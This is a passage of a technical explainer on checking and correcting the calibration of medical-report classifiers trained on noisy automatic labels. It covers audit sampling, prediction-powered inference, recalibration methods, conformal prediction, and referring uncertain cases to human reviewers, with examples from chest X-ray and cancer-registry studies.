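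If this pattern holds across the collection, a radiologist would say that about a fifth of the 65,833 reports don't discuss edema, and most of the uncertain labels don't mark a radiologist's doubt. Both studies used the uncertain label as their main evidence of doubt. It is one side of 93% of the disputes in the first study, and the entropy tracks it in the second. The rates in the full collection could be different, because Johnson and colleagues chose the reports to cover all the diagnoses instead of drawing a simple random sample.

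Both studies also miss most of the labellers' errors, because the two programs make them together. A count from the table shows that the radiologist rejected more than 20 negative labels from each program, while the programs disagree on fewer than 4% of reports. A model could be cautious about every disputed report and still be confidently wrong about many of the reports on which the programs agree.

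Clinicians who read only the report do not see the image either. In the 500 Stanford cases that Jain and colleagues studied, image readers saw edema in 78 patients. For 26 of them, the label from the report was negative, a category that includes reports that never mention edema. Both edema studies left out every report without an edema label, so they contain no patients whose reports never mention edema and cannot estimate how many patients with edema a classifier of this kind would miss.

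Manzo and Ive could now check some of their existing predictions against a radiologist's labels without retraining anything. According to PhysioNet, the site that distributes the collection, the collection's maintainers have released radiologist-verified labels for a small part of the official test set, which both studies used. The set's 1,277 edema reports come from at most 293 patients, and few of the reports have a radiologist's label. Those few would be enough to detect a large calibration error for reports in general, but they may include only a few dozen hedged reports, which are the subject of the studies' main claims.

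## How calibration is checked and corrected with few trusted labels

A few hundred trusted labels can be a better test of a classifier's probabilities than tens of thousands of automatic ones, because automatic labels test only agreement with the labeller. For example, the labeller described earlier misses 30% of patients with edema and wrongly marks 1% of the others. A model that learned its labels perfectly would understate every risk above about 3%, yet its points would lie on the diagonal of a reliability diagram drawn from those labels. Adding more automatic labels would make the diagram less noisy but would not show the error.

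### Drawing an audit sample

A hospital builds an audit sample by drawing cases at random and having clinicians label them under a written protocol, which specifies whether to judge the report or the X-ray. The clinicians shouldn't see the model's probability, because it could sway them.

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 reports that mention edema and can pay for 500 trusted labels. In a simple random sample, 200 of those labels would go to reports with a high probability of edema, where even a large error rarely changes the decision. The targeted audit in the table takes more reports from around the 10% decision threshold, where small errors can change the decision, and from those the classifier confidently marks negative, which nobody is likely to check again.

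| Model's probability of edema | Reports | Random audit | Targeted audit | Edema found in targeted audit | Reports each targeted label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 4,000 | 200 | 50 | 45 | 80 |
| 2% to 50% | 2,000 | 100 | 150 | 30 | 13.3 |
| Below 2% | 4,000 | 200 | 300 | 3 | 13.3 |

The targeted audit found edema in 78 of 500 reports (15.6%), but the estimated rate in the hospital is 40.4%. Multiplying each case by the number of reports it stands for gives this estimate, with 3,600 + 400 + 40 = 4,040 cases. Without this weighting, the confident negatives would appear to contain about 4% of the cases (3 of 78), when they contain about 1%.

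*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) chooses which examples get trusted labels by sampling in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after the models' predictions, then reweights. Followed strictly, that rule would pick few confident negatives. But a systematic labelling error produces such confident predictions, so confident negatives need a fixed quota of trusted labels, however certain the model is.

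If clinicians had found no edema among the 300 confident negatives, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed cases would still be about 1%. At a miss rate of m, the chance of finding no cases in 300 random draws is (1 − m)^300, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%. Up to 40 of the 4,000 patients could then have edema that the model missed. When no cases are found, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 labels without a single case. The three cases in the table raise the upper bound to about 2.6%.

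### Combining trusted and automatic labels

Automatic labels can make an audit go further if the trusted labels correct them. Prediction-powered inference takes the labeller's positive rate over all reports and subtracts its average excess in the audit sample:

estimated rate = p̂ − (1/m) Σⱼ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the positive rate over all reports, m is now the number of audited reports, and Ŷⱼ and Yⱼ are the automatic and trusted labels of audited report j. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average for any sample size and gives its variance. For the labeller above, with a 13.4% rate of edema, 10,000 automatic labels and a random audit of 500 reports, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.5 for the trusted labels alone. Reaching 1.0 without the automatic labels would take about 600 more trusted labels.

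*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an adaptive version of prediction-powered inference gives a more precise estimate than the trusted labels alone only if the automatic and trusted labels correlate strongly enough. For normally distributed data, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels, so 27 trusted labels require a correlation of 0.2. The limit will be somewhat different for yes-or-no labels. If a labeller marks every report in a group negative, its labels add no information about that group, and the estimate there depends entirely on clinicians' labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of trusted labels a study needs, which become the ordinary sample-size formulas when the automatic labels carry no information.

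### Three ways to recalibrate

If an audit shows that the probabilities are miscalibrated, the developer can often correct them without retraining the model. The three standard methods fit a curve that converts the model's outputs into better probabilities. Fitting the curve requires labelled reports that were not used in training, and testing the result requires further labels.

Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by one number, T, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The developer tries different values of T and keeps the one with the lowest log loss on the held-out reports. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two classes and T = 2, 90% becomes 75% and 1% becomes 9%.

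Platt scaling, for two classes, works on the log-odds z = log(p / (1 − p)) and has two adjustable numbers:

new probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

The slope a has the same effect as 1/T. The shift b raises or lowers all the log-odds by the same amount, which helps when a model consistently overstates or understates risk.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability never means a lower real risk. It sorts the reports by stated probability and merges neighbouring groups whenever the observed frequency falls from one to the next. If 24 of 800 reports in one group and 1 of 50 in the next higher group have edema, it merges the groups and gives all 850 reports a probability of 25/850, or 2.9%.

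The table shows each method fitted to the invented classifier from the earlier sections, with correct labels.

| Stated probability | Reports | Observed frequency | Temperature scaling (T = 1.35) | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75% | 84% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 50 | 60% | 57% | 47% | 60% |
| 30% | 50 | 10% | 35% | 27% | 10% |
| 1% | 800 | 3% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 3% |

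Temperature scaling moves the 30% group in the wrong direction because it fits a single parameter to all groups, and the 800 easy reports dominate the fit. Isotonic regression matches the observed frequency in every group, even when that frequency is due to chance. If an audit found no edema among 300 confident negatives, isotonic regression would assign that group a probability of exactly 0%, and the first missed case would make the log loss infinite. With only a few hundred trusted labels, Platt scaling is usually the safer choice.

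### Recalibrating on wrong labels

If the held-out labels are automatic, all three methods move the probabilities towards how often the labeller assigns each label. Isotonic regression on labels with 10% random flips would raise the bottom group from 1% to 12.4%. At a 10% threshold, the clinician would then act on every report, which is worse than not recalibrating.

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, measured this effect on medical image classifiers, with 20% of the calibration labels wrong. Temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.017 to 0.165 for one network that classified skin lesions and from 0.045 to 0.118 for one that classified chest X-rays. The wrong labels made the networks look less accurate than they were, so the procedure flattened probabilities that had been roughly right. Penso then corrected the accuracy of each group of predictions for the error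 rate e, with K classes:

corrected accuracy = (observed accuracy − e / (K − 1)) / (1 − e − e / (K − 1))

With this correction, ECE was 0.014 for skin lesions and 0.013 for chest X-rays, close to the results with correct labels (0.006 and 0.014).

That experiment assumed a known error rate. In another, on chest X-rays, the network estimated the rates during training. More than 60% of the images had no finding. When 5% of labels were wrong, the correction did worse than ignoring the errors, with an ECE of 0.129 compared with 0.057. When 20% were wrong, it did better, with an ECE of 0.056 compared with 0.116. Penso attributes the worse result to the unbalanced classes, which are normal in clinical data.

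### Inverting the noise formula

An audit also provides the labeller's error rates, and with those one can undo the distortion directly. With r0 again as the labeller's false-positive rate and r1 as its rate of missed cases, solving the label-noise formula for the true risk p gives

true risk = (learned probability − r0) / (1 − r0 − r1)

With r0 = 1% and r1 = 30%, a learned probability of 9.3% gives a corrected probability of (0.093 − 0.01) / 0.69, or 12%. The clinician could also leave the outputs unchanged and convert the threshold. A 10% threshold on true risk becomes 0.01 + 0.69 × 0.10, or 7.9%, on the learned scale.

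Few audits estimate the error rates precisely. A random audit of 500 reports with a 13.4% rate of edema contains 67 patients with the condition. If the labeller missed 20 of them, the best estimate of r1 is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 42%. If it also produced four false positives among the other 433 patients, the 95% interval for r0 is about 0.4% to 2.3%. The next table converts the same learned 9.3% using different values from those ranges.

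| Estimated r0 | r1 = 20% | r1 = 30% | r1 = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11.0% | 12.6% | 14.8% |
| 1% | 10.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% |
| 2% | 9.3% | 10.7% | 12.6% |

The decision at a 10% threshold changes in only one of the nine cells. In general, with hats for the estimates,

error in the estimated risk = [(r0 − r̂0) × (1 − p) + (r̂1 − r1) × p] / (1 − r̂0 − r̂1)

For a low-risk patient, p is close to zero, so an error in r0 enters the correction almost in full, while an error in r1 has little effect. A patient with a true risk of 2% has a learned probability of 2.4%. If the hospital sets r0 at 2% instead of the correct 1%, its estimate of the risk drops to 0.6%, and at 3% the estimate is negative.

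The inversion also assumes that error rates are the same for every report. For the denied fracture that CheXpert always labels positive, the formula would divide by zero because the labels contain no information about the truth, and only clinicians reading such reports can supply that information.

### Two methods from 2026

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, apply the inversion to individual labels. With the error rates above, a positive label counts as (1 − 0.01) / 0.69 = 1.43 and a negative one as −0.01. Neither value can be a probability, but the average of the corrected labels over a group is right. If 53 of 100 labels in a group are positive, the corrected labels average 75%. The noise-corrected calibration error is the ordinary ECE computed with these averages instead of the observed frequencies.

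With two labellers, the method can also estimate their error rates without any trusted labels. It splits the reports into those with high and low model scores. In each half it counts how often the first labeller, the second labeller and both give a positive label. These six numbers are enough to solve for six unknowns: two error rates per labeller and the disease rate in each half.

This works only if the labellers err independently and their error rates don't depend on the model's score. CheXpert and NegBio fail the first condition badly, since they share rules and, in MIMIC-CXR, a phrase list. Their shared errors would make them look more accurate than they are. Pairing a rule-based labeller with a language model would probably come closer to independence.

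Hanada and Futami tested the correction with simulated labellers on four datasets about income, credit, mortgages and medical spending. On the income data, recalibrating by replacing each group's probability with its observed frequency raised ECE from 0.066 to 0.092 without the correction, but lowered it to 0.008 with the correction. On the medical spending data, however, corrected temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.107 to 0.121. In a test with real human labels for photographs, uncorrected recalibration moved the model closer to the annotators' average answer but further from the reference labels.

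*LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly the model's probability contradicts each calibration label, gives the most contradicted labels the least weight, and then fits isotonic regression. The method needs neither error rates nor a second labeller. Over nine small datasets with 10% to 40% of labels wrong, the average ECE was 0.188 for the raw model, 0.147 for ordinary isotonic regression and 0.113 for LWCal. Platt scaling did not help. Isotonic regression on correct labels reached 0.057. A cautious variant of LWCal, which returns to the raw probabilities as contradictions become common, had a higher ECE than LWCal (0.122) but a better log loss.

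With 40% of labels wrong, LWCal was worse than the raw model (0.198 against 0.185). When most errors were missed positives, the usual pattern with diagnosis codes, LWCal still improved ECE but raised log loss from 0.428 to 0.450.

The team tested LWCal on tabular data with ensembles of decision trees, adding errors artificially and separately to the training and calibration labels. A rule-based labeller, however, makes the same mistakes in both sets of labels. A model that has learned those mistakes will predict the same wrong labels in the calibration set, and LWCal will give them full weight. It might also give less weight to a clinician's correct label if it contradicts the model's prediction, so developers shouldn't use LWCal on trusted labels.

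### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels for each report instead of a corrected probability. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the true label, such as 90% of the time, and takes n held-out reports with known labels. Each report gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its true label, so a bad prediction scores high. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 99 reports, that is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the set for a new report includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. A report with probabilities of 15% positive, 60% uncertain and 25% negative gets the set {uncertain, negative}.

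Conformal prediction guarantees that at least 90% of such sets contain the true label, however poor the model, if new reports come from the same population as the held-out ones. Because this guarantee is an average over all patients, it can hide the errors that matter most. With a 95% target, the method gives the invented classifier's 30% and 60% groups both labels and the other groups one label. The sets contain the true label for 951 of 1,000 reports, but all 24 missed patients in the bottom group get the set {no edema}. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of eye-disease screening, cautions that conformal prediction doesn't correct the underlying probabilities and that coverage near the target doesn't establish clinical usefulness.

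The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples, while a hospital usually calibrates once. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, classified images of colon tissue with a 90% coverage target. They found that 19% of calibrations with 10 cases gave less than 85% coverage, compared with none of those with 200 cases.

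Wrong calibration labels can raise or lower coverage. Random errors give some reports a label to which the model assigns low probability, which raises the scores and makes the prediction sets larger. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, calibrated on photographs with about 5% of labels wrong, and coverage rose from 90% to about 93%. In a simulation, relabelling the rarest classes as the most common one lowered coverage below the target. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, prove that the shift in a class's coverage depends on how the scores of its true members differ from the scores of the cases that carry its label.

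Missed findings are dangerous because they can make prediction sets leave out a condition too often. Suppose a hospital wants its sets to include edema for 90% of the patients who have it, and calibrates on the reports labelled positive. In the invented example, a labeller that misses the 24 patients in the bottom group leaves 110 of the 134 edema patients, mostly those to whom the model gives a high probability of edema. The method would then include edema only when that probability is 60% or more. This threshold covers 105 of the 110 labelled patients, or 95%, but only 78% of all 134.

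Conformal methods have had mixed results on medical text. Hwang, Gudumotu and Ahmadnia (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Text Classification in a Multi-Label Setting for Risk-Sensitive Systems*, sorted medical transcriptions into eight categories, mostly specialties. With a 5% error target, the error rate was 5.3%, but the average prediction set contained 6.1 of the 8 labels. In *THCM-CAL* (2025), the prediction sets captured 90% of the ICD codes in a collection of hospital records, but this figure does not measure coverage of diseases the codes leave out.

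*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal prediction's guarantee with radiologists' judgement. A model wrote ten candidate reports for each X-ray study, and each method had to pick a set with at least one acceptable report. For calibration, a report was acceptable if its CheXbert labels matched the original report's well enough. Radiologists then judged the candidates for 97 studies against the images. With a 70% target, one method picked about five reports per study and included an acceptable one in 67% to 68% of cases. Another reached 75% to 76% by returning nearly all ten.

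The close match to the target offers limited reassurance. Across studies, the correlation between the CheXbert score and the radiologists' verdicts was −0.13, indistinguishable from zero. The radiologists accepted 39% of all candidates, so a set of five would often contain a good one regardless of how the method chose the set. They also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports used as the standard.

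### When clinicians disagree

Trusted labels have errors too. The physician in Jo and colleagues' study changed 3% of the labels for cancer recurrence on a second reading. That error rate is too high for an audit that aims to show a miss rate below 1%, because a reader who wrongly marks even 1% of healthy patients as positive will report about three cases in 300 when the model missed none. A second clinician should therefore read every positive found among the model's confident negatives.

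People disagree on some cases however carefully they read. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three radiologists with the majority vote of a panel of five others, who had labelled 500 chest X-rays for nine findings, including edema. The three matched the majority about 95% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 63% when it split three to two. The team argues that when a third doctor settles a disagreement between two, the resulting label is just one more opinion.

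The labeling protocol changes what a calibrated probability means for ambiguous cases. Suppose 60% of radiologists would call edema on each of 100 reports. If one randomly chosen radiologist reads each report, about 60 get a positive label. If the majority of five decides, about 68 do, and with a very large panel, nearly all 100 do. A model that assigns each report a 60% probability would look calibrated against the single readings but badly underconfident against the large panel's majority vote. If the probability should reflect how doubtful a case is, single independent readings or the share of positive votes are a better reference than the majority vote.

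### Moving to another hospital

A model that is calibrated in one hospital may be miscalibrated in another, even if radiologists in both write the same way. Suppose 30% of reports in the first hospital describe patients with edema, compared with 10% in the second. The odds of edema before reading the report fall from 3:7 to 1:9, so every patient's odds shrink by a factor of about 3.9. A report that should get a 20% probability in the first hospital should get 6% in the second, which is below a 10% threshold.

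The labeller's error rates can also differ between hospitals, as CheXpert's much lower score for recognising doubt on the Boston reports suggests. An inversion that uses error rates from one hospital's audit could therefore be wrong at another.

Penso points out that calibration data from the original source usually understates a model's overconfidence at a new site, because the model tends to be more accurate on the original data. The conformal guarantee also no longer holds, because the new patients don't come from the population used to set the cut-off. A new hospital needs its own audit sample. If it can label only a small one, it could keep the slope from the first hospital's Platt scaling and re-estimate just the shift, which corrects for a different disease rate but not for new wording.

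## How uncertain cases are sent to human reviewers

Even a well-calibrated classifier leaves some reports in doubt, and a hospital can have a person read those. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The classifier gives each report a probability of edema, and the system turns it into a referral score, such as the entropy, the mutual information of an ensemble or an expected cost.
2. The system refers the report if its score is among the highest in the batch, or if the score passes a fixed cut-off.
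3. A reviewer decides what to do about each referred report.
4. For every other report, the system compares the probability with the decision threshold, and nobody reads the text.

Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers is also known as selective prediction, abstention or learning to defer, and Popat and Ive call it referral learning. A developer can choose which cases to refer using a separate score, or train the model with "refer" as an extra class that it can choose for a penalty. Popat and Ive prefer the separate score, partly because it makes the share of referred cases much easier to change.

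### Referral curves

A referral curve plots a measure of performance, such as accuracy, against the referral rate, which is the share of all cases that the system refers to human reviewers. The table gives four points on the curve for the invented classifier from the earlier sections, which predicts edema when its stated probability is above 50%. It refers its least confident predictions first, starting with the 50 reports at a stated probability of 60%, then the 50 at 30%, then the 100 at 90%.

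| Referral rate | Accuracy on the reports the classifier keeps | Overall accuracy, reviewer always right | Overall accuracy, reviewer right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 94.3% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 94.6% | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 95.6% |

Developers compare the classifier's curve of accuracy against referral rate with two others. Random referral leaves accuracy on the kept reports at 92.6% on average, however many reports go to the reviewer. Ideal referral sends the 74 wrong predictions first, so accuracy reaches 100% at a referral rate of 7.4%, but no real system can do this because it requires the correct answers in advance.

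Accuracy on the kept reports measures how well the score finds errors and doesn't depend on the reviewer. Patient outcomes depend on the whole system, including the reviewer. Raising the referral rate from 5% to 10% slightly improves accuracy on the kept reports. But if the reviewer is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy stays at 94.1%, because the classifier had already classified 90% of the extra reports correctly.

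A fixed budget, such as 100 reports a day, makes the workload predictable and needs only a good ranking. But the number of reviews stays the same when the number of doubtful reports changes. In a week with twice as many doubtful reports as the budget covers, half of them get no review, and in a quiet week the reviewers read reports that don't need it. Ranking also requires a batch, so an urgent report has to wait for the others or be ranked against last week's scores.

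A fixed cut-off treats each report the same way whenever it arrives, so the reviewers' workload varies. It also works well only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. If a classifier becomes overconfident at a new hospital, fewer reports fall in the doubtful range and go to reviewers, even though the classifier is making more mistakes. A fixed review budget would at least keep the number of reviews constant.

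### Which reports are worth a review

The cost-based rule adds a third action to the earlier choice between acting and doing nothing. Let R be the cost of a review, on the scale where a missed case costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 9p and acting has an expected cost of 1 − p. A review is the cheapest option when R is below both:

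R / C_FN < p < 1 − R / C_FP

With R = 0.3, the review band runs from 0.3 / 9 = 3.3% to 1 − 0.3 = 70%. A hospital that chooses this value is willing to do 30 reviews to prevent one missed case. Review reduces expected loss the most at the two-action threshold of 10%, which lies inside the band.

| Probability of edema | Entropy | Cheapest cost without a review | Saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|
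| 1% | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

When the risk of edema is 5%, the classifier predicts no edema with 95% confidence. A reviewer should still read the report, because leaving the patient untreated has an expected loss of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for a review. Ranking reports by entropy would put this one near the end of the queue, behind reports with an 80% risk, for which treating the patient immediately has a lower expected loss than a review. An entropy cut-off low enough to include the 5% report would also refer every report with a risk between 5% and 95%.

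Ranking reports by the saving from review, min(9p, 1 − p) − R, works better. Suppose the hospital has recalibrated the invented classifier, giving its four groups probabilities of 75%, 60%, 10% and 3%, and can review 100 of every 1,000 reports. Ranking by entropy selects the 50 reports at 60% and then 50 of those at 75%, which lowers the total expected loss from 306 to 303.5. Ranking by saving selects the groups at 10% and 60%, which lowers it to 271.

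Calibration errors near the lower edge of the band can keep reports from getting a review they need. The invented classifier's 800 easy reports have a real risk of 3%, just outside the band. If the real risk were 4% while the classifier still stated 1%, all 800 would need a review but not get one.

Real reviews take time, contain errors and keep patients waiting. If the reviewer misses a share m of the patients with edema and wrongly flags a share f of the others, and if waiting does harm D to each patient with edema, the expected cost of a review is

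R + 9mp + f(1 − p) + Dp

The next table solves for the band under four sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions about the review | Refer from | Refer up to |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.3, always right, no delay | 3.3% | 70% |
| Costs 0.5 because reviewers are busy | 5.6% | 50% |
| Costs 0.3, and the reviewer is wrong for 10% of patients with and without edema | 4.9% | 33% |
| Costs 0.3, always right, but waiting costs each patient with edema 1 | 3.8% | 35% |

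The lower edge hardly moves, while the upper edge drops by half in the last two rows. Treating a patient with a 50% risk has a small expected loss on this scale, so even a modest flaw in the review makes immediate treatment the better choice. The band closes when the review cost R is 0.9. A hospital with too few reviewers can raise R in the formula until the number of reports in the band fits their time, which drops the least valuable reviews first.

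### Referral tests on dementia and depression

Popat and Ive tested referral on two kinds of text. The first was 474 transcripts of people describing a drawing of a busy household scene, a standard language test. Just over half came from people with Alzheimer's disease. The second was 813 hospital discharge summaries, 222 of them from patients with depression. The researchers trained several recurrent networks (an older design that reads text word by word) and several versions of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and ranked the models' predictions by uncertainty.

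On the dementia transcripts, uncertain predictions were wrong more often, and referring them beat random referral for every measure. The best model, an ensemble of RoBERTa networks, was 82.9% accurate without referral. Referring 10% of cases improved accuracy on the rest by more than three points. If that gain applies to the best model, it had misclassified about 44% of the referred transcripts, compared with 17% overall, so the uncertainty score was useful but far from ideal. At a referral rate of about 15%, the model passed the 88.1% that Popat and Ive give as the best earlier result. However, the earlier result covered every case, while the model's accuracy after referral leaves out the hardest ones.

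Popat and Ive had only one label for each transcript, so they had to assume a reviewer who is never wrong. They could run a more realistic test on the discharge summaries, which several pairs of annotators, each pair made up of a junior doctor and a researcher, had labelled independently. The annotators disagreed on about 10% of the summaries. Popat and Ive took the majority label as the truth and gave the simulated reviewer the minority label wherever there was one, which made the reviewer 90% accurate.

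With that reviewer, referring more notes still raised the model's accuracy on the notes it kept, but the combined accuracy of model and reviewer stayed flat instead of rising. Popat and Ive explain that the model and the reviewer were each right about 90% of the time, and that referring notes by the model's uncertainty alone ignores which of them is more likely to be right on a given note.

They then changed the score to the model's uncertainty minus the human uncertainty. Human uncertainty is the share of annotators who disagreed with the majority, so a note with two votes for "no depression" and one for "depression" has a human uncertainty of one third. With this score, F1 improved by 5.5% at referral rates up to 20%, compared with 3% for the model's uncertainty alone.

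That gain is probably an upper limit, because the score used the annotators' actual disagreement, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new note. Popat and Ive wanted to predict the disagreement from the text, but only 73 notes had any, too few to train a reliable predictor. The simulated reviewer was also wrong on exactly those 73 notes, so subtracting the disagreement lowers the priority of every note the reviewer would get wrong. The 3% and 5.5% may not be comparable either, because the 3% seems to describe only the kept notes and the 5.5% the whole dataset.

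Popat and Ive acknowledge that subtracting human uncertainty also has a clinical drawback. When doctors disagree about a note but the model is confident, the note is not sent for human review, even though the model's confidence may come from a crude reading of it. Popat and Ive suggest that some hospitals might prefer to add the two uncertainties, so that people review every case that is hard for either doctors or the model.

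Referral doesn't always work as well as it did on the dementia transcripts. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that withholding the 40% most uncertain predictions raised accuracy on outpatient visits by 15%. On four of their five small mental health datasets, however, most uncertainty scores ranked errors little better than chance, and on one set of descriptions of anxiety the softmax score did worse than chance. When a note could have many diagnosis codes, withholding single codes raised accuracy far more than withholding whole notes, but F1 fell once the model withheld more than about 10% of the codes. They attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities for individual codes, which meant that a common cut-off discarded too many correct findings for some codes.

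### Cancer registries

American cancer registries refer uncertain cases to human reviewers on a national scale. The Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results (SEER) program of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) collects data from registries that cover about 48% of the US population and record more than 850,000 new cancers a year. Most of the information comes from pathology reports, and for decades trained registrars read them all.

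The registries' software now runs two classifiers first. According to the SEER manual, one identifies reports of cancers that the registry has to record. Reports it rejects are used only for follow-up and then leave the workflow. The other classifier codes the remaining reports, and those it can't code go to a registrar.

Hanson (2024), in *AI in Medicine*, describes the coding model, which comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It assigns five items, including the site of the tumour (70 categories) and its cell type (626 categories), and it has an extra class for abstaining. If q is the probability the model gives to abstaining and L is its log loss on the ordinary classes, the training loss is

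(1 − q) × L + a × log(1 / (1 − q))

The developer sets the penalty a. If the log loss L is below a, the total loss is lowest when q, the probability of abstaining, is 0, and the model commits to a code. If L is above a, the total loss is lowest when 1 − q = a / L. For example, a model that gives the correct code a probability of 25% has a log loss of 1.39, and with a = 0.7 it minimizes the total loss by putting about half of its probability on abstaining. If a is near zero, abstaining adds almost nothing to the loss, so the model may abstain on everything.

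Hanson gives two figures for the share of reports the model codes, about 32% (some 270,000 reports) on one slide and 23% to 27% on another, both with more than 98% accuracy across all the items. When the model abstains, the registrar still sees its predictions as suggestions. *Path-BigBird* (2024) also reports a share of about 25%, so roughly three in four reports still went to a person.

At 98% accuracy on 270,000 reports a year, up to 5,400 reports that no registrar has read would have a wrong code. If the 98% applies to each of the five items separately, up to 10% of the reports could contain a wrong item. *CAT*, a 2018 paper on the same problem, requires the algorithm to err no more often than human experts, but describes this as implausible even in the best circumstances because registrars consult information outside the report. The algorithm can avoid this difficulty by abstaining on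 most reports.

In March 2024, NCI estimated that the system saved about 14,000 hours of work a year. That is less than four minutes for each of 230,000 reports. At the same rate, the other 620,000 would take about 38,000 hours, and probably more, because the model handles the easier reports. NCI was aiming for 50% coverage by the end of 2024, but Hanson's higher figure that September was 32%.

By then, 22 registries used the model, including four outside SEER, and new installations of the software included it by default. The US health department's inventory of its AI systems, *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*, lists the system's stage as "Implementation and Assessment" and classes the system as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting, because a wrong code affects statistics, not a patient's treatment. A hospital that wanted to act on edema predictions would need stronger evidence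 than the registries did.

ORNL, the Oak Ridge laboratory, says its technology helped cut the time from diagnosis to processed report from 22 months to 14, and that the next goal is two months. The effect on reporting delay is real but easy to overstate, because NCI still allows 22 months for its official statistics. Cancers diagnosed in 2023 therefore appeared in April 2026. The 14-month figure matches an early submission each February, which SEER uses for preliminary estimates that it later revises. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of artificial intelligence in advancing population-based cancer registration* that a pilot delivered data about two months after the end of the year, and that cancer rates were similar after adjustment for missing cases. They warn that relying on such data alone leaves less time to check them.

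Narrower tasks need fewer referrals. The model in *Automatic information extraction from childhood cancer pathology reports* (2022) reached an F1 of 0.987 while abstaining on 14.8% of reports. In *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports*, deferring 27.1% of reports to human reviewers raised recall from 0.894 to 0.969.

The metastasis model defers some kinds of report much more often than others, which the averages don't show. According to Hanson, at a confidence cut-off of 95.5% the model abstained on 18% of the reports without metastasis, 48% of those with it and 69% of those where the text left the question open. The higher recall therefore applies to only about half of the reports with metastasis, and reviewers have to find the rest. Reports with metastasis make up about 44% of the deferred reports, compared with a quarter of all the data.

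### Choosing the workload in Kentucky

The first classifier, which decides whether a report is reportable, doesn't abstain, so it either sends each report onward or removes it. The Kentucky registry uses a version trained on reports from Seattle, and it sent too many irrelevant reports to the staff. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, trained a replacement on 1.4 million Kentucky reports.

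They trained it three times, with different weights for the two kinds of error, and tested each version on 418,166 other reports. The table shows their error rates as approximate numbers of reports.

| Weighting during training | Reportable reports missed | Non-reportable reports sent to staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,700 | 5,500 |
| 15 to 1 | 480 | 25,400 |
| 30 to 1 | 310 | 33,700 |

They had decided in advance to use the version with the lowest rate of missed cases that kept false alarms under 10%, which was the middle one. Compared with no weighting, it requires about six extra reviews for each additional report it catches. Moving from the middle version to the third would have required about 50 extra reviews for each additional report, although rounding makes that figure imprecise. The choice implies that they considered catching a report worth more than six extra reviews but fewer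 than about 50.

With the Seattle model, staff would have had to read about 48,000 non-reportable reports from the same test set, nearly twice as many as with the Kentucky model, and would have missed 1.0% of reportable reports instead of 0.3%. Hands and colleagues note that the comparison isn't entirely independent, because some of the Kentucky training reports had already passed through the Seattle model.

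### How reliable the reviewers are

Reviewers' errors depend on their instructions and on how much time they have. At the Kentucky registry, a single specialist sorts each incoming report quickly and keeps anything that might be reportable. Hands and colleagues had two other specialists independently read 600 of the reports in full, and a third settle any disagreements. Of 300 reports kept by the quick reading, 62 were not reportable. One of the two careful readers called 247 of the 600 reportable, and the other called 219.

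Keeping too many reports was deliberate and does little harm at the first stage, but the registry also trains classifiers on these labels. The Kentucky model's output matched 61 of the 62 wrong labels, so a classifier can systematically repeat errors that come from reviewers' caution.

Reviewers who see the model's prediction may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) divides this bias into following wrong advice and failing to act because no advice came. It cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a recent language model showed the bias in their diagnoses.

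Reviewers can be much less accurate when an AI suggestion is wrong than when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

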